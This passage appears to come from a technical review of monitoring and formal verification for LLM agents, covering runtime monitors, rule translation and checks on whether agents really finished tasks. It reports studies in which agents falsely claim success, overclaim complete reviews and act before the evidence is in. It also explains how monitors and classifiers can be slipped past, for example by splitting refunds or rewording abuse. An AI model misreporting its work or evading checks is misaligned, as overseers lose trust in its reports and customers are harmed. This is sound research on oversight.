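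Adding the monitor to agents that already had verified plans raised safe success on the airline tasks from 50% to 60% with GPT-5.4-mini and from 38% to 62% with Gemini 3 Flash. Overall success did not fall with either model. An agent that already has a permitted next step loses little when the monitor rejects a forbidden one.

On Toolathlon, in contrast, Soteria improved compliance but reduced the number of tasks completed. With Soteria, Opus 4.6 completed 18.6% of tasks instead of 30.2%, all of them within the rules.

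Soteria's advantage is also less certain than it appears in the table. In five repeat runs of the airline test with GPT-5.4-mini, safe success averaged 50.8% for Soteria and 48.0% for AgentSpec, with overlapping intervals. Soteria had only three planning retries in that test instead of eight. It had zero violations largely because its monitor enforced the same rules that the scoring used. People had to check and complete those rules by hand, and the team corrected some of them while auditing the results. Planning was expensive in conversations because the agent makes a new plan at every turn. An airline task with Opus 4.6 cost 80 cents instead of 32.

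Soteria rejects any plan that contains a cycle, so an agent that follows its plan exactly takes a limited number of steps. In the mode used for guidance, however, the agent may leave the plan, and then only the experiment's 100-step limit guarantees that the run ends.

### Reconciling the results

The experiments' results differ partly because they count different things as violations. Sah and colleagues count a whole run as unsafe if it contains even one invented identifier. OSGuard inspects the state of the computer, VeriGuard counts successful attacks, and Soteria checks sequences of tool calls against formulas. An unguarded GPT-5.4-mini complied with Soteria's rules in 64% of airline tasks. A safe success rate near zero therefore reflects a strict audit as well as weak models, and it shouldn't be assumed to apply to another agent.

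Model size also matters, but no experiment isolates its effect. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* rates the certainty of the Verifier Tax finding as very low and found no independent replication of its figures. Reddy and colleagues and the Soteria team come closest to testing enforcement on strong models, but the models they used, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, are already several releases old.

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents behave without such enforcement, using five models, including the newer Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its benchmark, SafeActBench, has 656 cases that check whether an agent has established the necessary facts before it acts. For example, before refunding a duplicate charge, the agent has to confirm that this particular charge is a duplicate, and looking up another charge for the same amount does not count.

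Lin and colleagues showed Claude Opus 5 a proposed action and asked whether to allow, block or defer it. In its usual scaffold, Claude Code, the model was right in 97.7% of cases. When it had to investigate and act for itself, it succeeded in 60.3% of the cases that called for a single action. The main fault was acting too early. Across all models and scaffolds, agents acted before the evidence was complete in 37.0% to 66.9% of the runs in which they acted. The rate was 38.8% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and 45.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. When agents completed the evidence before acting, they succeeded 93.2% to 100% of the time in nine of the ten combinations of model and scaffold.

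A monitor that required the evidence first would therefore block many actions, even with these models. The high success rate after agents gathered the evidence suggests that many blocked agents could recover if the monitor reported which fact was missing. This is a guess, because agents may have gathered the evidence unprompted mainly in easier cases. Asking the model to be careful is a poor substitute for the monitor. In a follow-up with three of the other models, Lin and colleagues made a decisive record unavailable, and the agents still acted in about half of the runs. Warning them that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect.

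The newest models still take unsafe actions. *SayDo* (2026) tests models that direct robots, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, in six settings. Taken together, the models carried out the hazardous action in 13% to 47% of episodes, depending on the setting. In versions of the tasks that offered a safe alternative, the range was 3% to 29%.

### Finite tests and endless runs

A benchmark has to stop every run at some point, so it measures completion as a bounded response, meaning that the agent finishes before a deadline. The test with 80 turns makes later success look unlikely for those retail tasks but doesn't rule it out. A perfect completion rate would show that the agent met the deadline on every task in the test, but not whether it would do so on the next one.

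Testing can reveal a safety violation but cannot rule out later ones. If an agent completes 207 independent tasks without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as 1.4% per task at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent handling 100 tasks a day would average more than one violation a day. Soteria's result of zero violations is stronger evidence of safety than this calculation implies, because its monitor checks every call, whatever the task. The experiment mainly shows that agents can still complete tasks under such a monitor.

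Benchmarks also start each task with a fresh database and an empty history. The ticket agent's database keeps every earlier change, so if the agent merges customer records wrongly today, a ticket next month can become unanswerable. A success rate measured on separate tasks predicts success over a long run only if the tasks do not affect each other and the mix of tickets stays the same.

The most serious failure for a queue is a ticket that blocks the ones behind it, and average scores don't show this. Task 39 counts as one failed task out of 50 in the airline benchmark, but without a turn counter, a ticket like it could hold up the rest of the queue for as long as the agent runs.

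## How well "harm" and "finished" can be written as checkable conditions

Every guarantee so far depends on a written condition, and a proof cannot show that the condition was a good choice. Suppose the ticket agent's operator writes that any refund over 100 dollars needs a manager's approval. If the agent pays 150 dollars as two refunds of 75, a monitor that enforces the rule perfectly will allow both. The rule as written doesn't express what the operator intended. A formal version of the rule can also fail to match the operator's wording, and researchers have mostly measured this second kind of error.

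### Translating plain language into formal conditions

*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review by Dantas and colleagues, identifies translation as the bottleneck. It reports that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) were semantically correct. A PDDL planning task consists of a domain file, which lists the possible actions with their preconditions and effects, and a problem file, which lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. The goal formally defines "finished", so these figures bear more directly on completion than on prohibitions.

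*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) paired task descriptions with correct problem files in three textbook domains (stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles). Models had to write the problem file from the description and the domain file. Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% had valid syntax and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% described the right task. For about 70% of the descriptions, a planner would therefore have produced a valid plan for the wrong task.

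Zuo and colleagues turn each file into a graph of objects and facts, add every fact that the goal implies, and test whether some matching of the objects makes the two graphs identical. Comparing the text of the files would not work, because the same goal can be written in many ways.

The 34.2% is for a different model, Gemma 2 27B, after further training on the benchmark's own training tasks, so the two figures are not a range across many models. They also partly reflect formatting errors. The models often added object types that the domain did not use, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake.

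Newer models do much better. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 60 tasks from Planetarium. On the first attempt, GPT-4.1-mini wrote a semantically correct file for 18.3% of them, GPT-5.5 for 93.2% and Claude Opus 4.7 for 96.7%. After up to two rounds of repair, Opus 4.7 reached 100%. These tasks were fairly small, averaging about 18 facts, while four in five Planetarium problems have more than 40. But GPT-4.1-mini's low score shows that they were not trivial.

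PDDL 2.1, a later version of the language, adds the numbers and time needed to express spending limits and deadlines. Rosa and colleagues also tested 60 tasks of this kind. Between 93% and 100% of the two newer models' final files passed all the automatic checks, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference file. The comparison was strict, so a mismatch is not necessarily an error. On the Planetarium tasks, 96.7% of Opus 4.7's first attempts had the right meaning, but only 73.4% passed the comparison. The true error rate on tasks with numbers and time is therefore unknown. Using a language model as a critic did not settle it either, since the GPT-4.1-mini critic agreed with the human verdict on 13 of 24 files checked by hand.

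These tests also start from complete, precise descriptions. *PDDLCoder* (2026) notes that Planetarium assumes fixed domains, so the model never has to decide which facts and actions matter. An operator who writes "treat customers fairly" hasn't specified which ones matter.

Dantas and colleagues rate the translation figure in their review as weak evidence. They searched six databases in May 2026 and included 38 studies, with one reviewer doing the original screening. In September, three of them screened 37 records from a repeated search and agreed closely, but they also found ten eligible studies that the original search had missed. They graded nine main claims with GRADE, a scale from medicine, and gave seven of them, including the translation figure, the lowest rating, "Very Low". This rating means that the true value is likely to differ substantially from the estimate, and the results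 of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 do differ substantially from it. One of the two claims rated "Moderate" is that over 90% of translations into temporal logic have correct syntax, which doesn't measure whether they have the right meaning. The review's warning that a checker with a wrong formula can report "no violation found" for an unsafe plan still applies.

### Three kinds of condition

Even a faithful translation needs something to refer to. "No reply is abusive" is easy to write as a formula, but a program can evaluate it only if something determines which replies are abusive. The ticket agent's conditions differ in what settles them:

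| What settles the condition | Harm | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| A program, from the trace | a deletion came before its approval | the refund is in the payment records |
| A classifier | a reply was abusive | a reply answered the question |
| Later events, or events outside the trace | the customer lost money by following the advice | the problem did not come back |

The log contains enough information for the program to check the approval requirement. It also contains the full text of every reply, but no exact rule separates abusive replies from the rest. A list of forbidden words is an exact rule, but it would allow "people like you shouldn't own a computer". To detect abusive replies, the operator needs a classifier, which is a program, usually a trained model, that assigns labels and sometimes gets them wrong.

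Harm to the customer may not appear in the trace. Suppose the agent tells a customer that a warranty runs until June when it really ends in May, and the customer misses the deadline weeks after the ticket closed. If the customer complains, the monitor can detect the harm but can no longer prevent it. A customer who never learns that the advice was wrong won't complain, so the monitor will have nothing to detect.

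The operator can replace a condition that a program can't check with one that it can. "No customer complains within 30 days" is checkable, but it misses customers who are harmed and don't complain. A better substitute is that any warranty date in a reply must match the date in the product's record, because the monitor can check this before the reply goes out. This prevents only one cause of harm, and only if the monitor can find the date in the reply.

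### What a classifier does to a guarantee

Suppose the monitor blocks every reply that a classifier labels abusive. The operator can prove that no reply with that label ever goes out, whatever the model writes and however long the agent runs. But the operator wanted a guarantee about abusive replies, and the classifier misses some of them. If 1% of proposed replies are abusive and the classifier misses 10% of those, one proposed reply in 1,000 is abusive and gets through. At 100 proposed replies a day, the agent sends an abusive reply every ten days on average, and over a long run it will almost certainly send at least one.

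Retries can make this worse. If the scaffold returns each rejected reply to the model and the model rewords the abuse, every attempt gives the classifier another chance to miss it. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%. Handing the ticket to a person after three rejected replies would reduce that chance to 27.1%.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports results for a classifier that detects false success, in which an agent claims to have completed a task but the final state of the system shows otherwise. When set to flag 10% of customer-service conversations, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its alarms were wrong. In 1,000 conversations, it would raise 100 alarms, 50 of them correct. Those 50 are 72% of about 69 false successes, so it would miss about 19.

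The share of correct alarms also depends on how common the fault is. If only 1% of conversations were false successes and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, about 12% of its alarms would be correct. The error rates can also change. In a preliminary test, Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in confident language, which reversed the verdict in roughly 20% to 25% of cases. A monitor that relies on a classifier therefore gives an estimate that applies to conversations like those tested, whereas the proof of the approval requirement covers every possible conversation.

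### Rules about recorded actions

Some researchers avoid classifiers by writing rules only about what the trace records. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) records each tool call with its name, arguments, result and position. Its rules use linear temporal logic, with added variables for values that occur in the trace. For example, `G(search -> F cite)` means that a citation eventually follows every search. With variables, a rule can require the agent to close each particular file it opens.

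Before each tool call, their monitor adds the proposed call to the trace and checks whether the extended trace definitely breaks a rule. A rule that something must eventually happen can't be definitely broken while the run continues, so the monitor checks such rules only when the run ends. The ticket agent's outer loop never ends, so its scaffold would have to check each ticket as a separate run and use the turn counter to ensure that the run finishes.

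After a run, AgentLTL computes a compliance score by dividing the total weight of the rules the agent followed by the total weight of all the rules. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 types of workflow, using arithmetic tools with names such as `tool_a`. In one mode, the monitor blocked a forbidden call and issued a warning, but allowed the call if the model repeated it unchanged. This raised the average scores of five of the seven models, with the largest gain from 0.596 to 0.867. A stricter mode ended the run after three violations of the same rule, and three models had their lowest score in that mode.

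Models that followed the procedure more closely did not always answer more tasks correctly. Without enforcement, Qwen3-Next-80B had a higher compliance score than DeepSeek-V4-Pro (0.874 versus 0.735), but it answered 43.3% of tasks correctly, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94.4% correctly.

Elkoussy and Perez also tried to express "the answer is supported by evidence" as a rule about the trace. Their version requires every name, file path and number in the answer to appear in some tool's output. A program can check this exactly, but an answer can meet the rule without being supported by evidence. If the ticket agent writes that order 4417 will arrive on Friday, the reply passes as long as "4417" and "Friday" both appear somewhere in the tool outputs, even if Friday is the delivery date of another order. A refusal that contains no names, file paths or numbers passes automatically.

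The rule accepted 20.9% of a set of answers about software repositories, while a language-model judge accepted 6.4%. They gave the same verdict on 77.6% of the answers, but random verdicts at those acceptance rates would match on about 75%. This shows that the rule and the judge were measuring different things, but not which was right, since the judge can also be wrong.

The benchmark derives its rules automatically from a known correct run. In deployment, experts would have to write them, and Elkoussy and Perez did not study how often experts make mistakes.

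*An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) borrows its method from the testing of computer chips. Its assertions describe the expected order of tool calls and ignore the wording of the agents' messages. The demonstration has a weather agent that passes greetings and farewells to two other agents. One assertion is:

```
xferToGreeting >> sayHello + xferToWeather
```

If control passes to the greeting agent, the next tool call must say hello, and the one after that must return control to the weather agent. In ten runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no assertion failed. In ten more runs with a small Llama model in the greeting and farewell agents, some runs broke an assertion, and the monitor reported it. Ten runs without a failure are weak evidence about the stronger model, because at the 95% confidence level its violation rate could still be as high as 26% per run.

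Each of these assertions covers a fixed number of steps, so it is a safety property and can be checked before the run ends. But in the demonstration, the step count advances only when an agent calls a tool. If the greeting agent takes control and then hangs, the assertion neither succeeds nor fails, so detecting the hang would also require a clock. The assertions also cannot detect a wrong weather report, because they check only that the agent called the weather tool.

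### When the model reports that it has finished

The model can end the ticket agent's inner loop by calling a tool that closes the ticket. The trace proves that the call took place, but neither the trace nor a message announcing the refund proves that the customer received the money.

Advani compared such messages with the actual outcome in 9,876 customer-service runs by eight model families. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 (35.6%) ended with a claim of success. The share was 45% to 48% in airline and retail tasks but 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Independent checking may discourage false claims, although the telecom tasks differ in other ways.

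Language-model judges were poor at detecting false claims of success. Given one false claim and one true one, the best judge would rate the false one as more suspicious only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to treat confident language as evidence of completion, and giving them the full task specification did not solve the problem.

More recent judges do better when they are told what to look for. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In one session, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". The tests did not check delivery, and the agent had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user wanted updated had not changed.

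They then had GPT-6 Astra compare each claim with the record of the agent's work. When asked only to find unfaithful claims, it caught 59.71% of them. With guidance based on the types of error the researchers had found, it caught 86.98%, and 90.93% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. This makes it useful, but it still misses about one unfaithful claim in eight.

A program can replace the judge for some claims. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review collections of files and used the tool calls to determine which files each agent had opened. Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed its review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not disclose that it had left files unopened. The combined share ranged from 59.0%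 for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. These rates should not be applied to other work, because the five scenarios were deliberately demanding. Simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

A scaffold could refuse to accept a review until the agent had opened every file. This would rule out the false claims that Smyth and colleagues counted, but it would not guarantee a good review. They counted a file as opened if the agent saw a single line unique to it, and in 17.8% of the runs that opened every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. A stricter scaffold could require the agent to read every line, but agents that had read all the lines needed to identify a planted defect still reported it only 83.2% of the time. The stricter requirement is closer to a proper review, but no program can check from the trace whether the agent understood what it read.

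The ticket agent's scaffold can treat the model's attempt to close a ticket as a request and check the result before closing it. For a refund, a program can compare the payment record with the order. When a customer has only asked a question, no record changes, so the scaffold needs a classifier or the customer's confirmation, with a time limit for the reply. The service requirement still holds, because the turn counter hands the ticket to a person if no attempt passes the check. If the check rejects a good answer, a person receives a ticket that needed no more work. If it accepts a bad one, the ticket closes and the log shows the requirement was met, even though the customer still has the problem.
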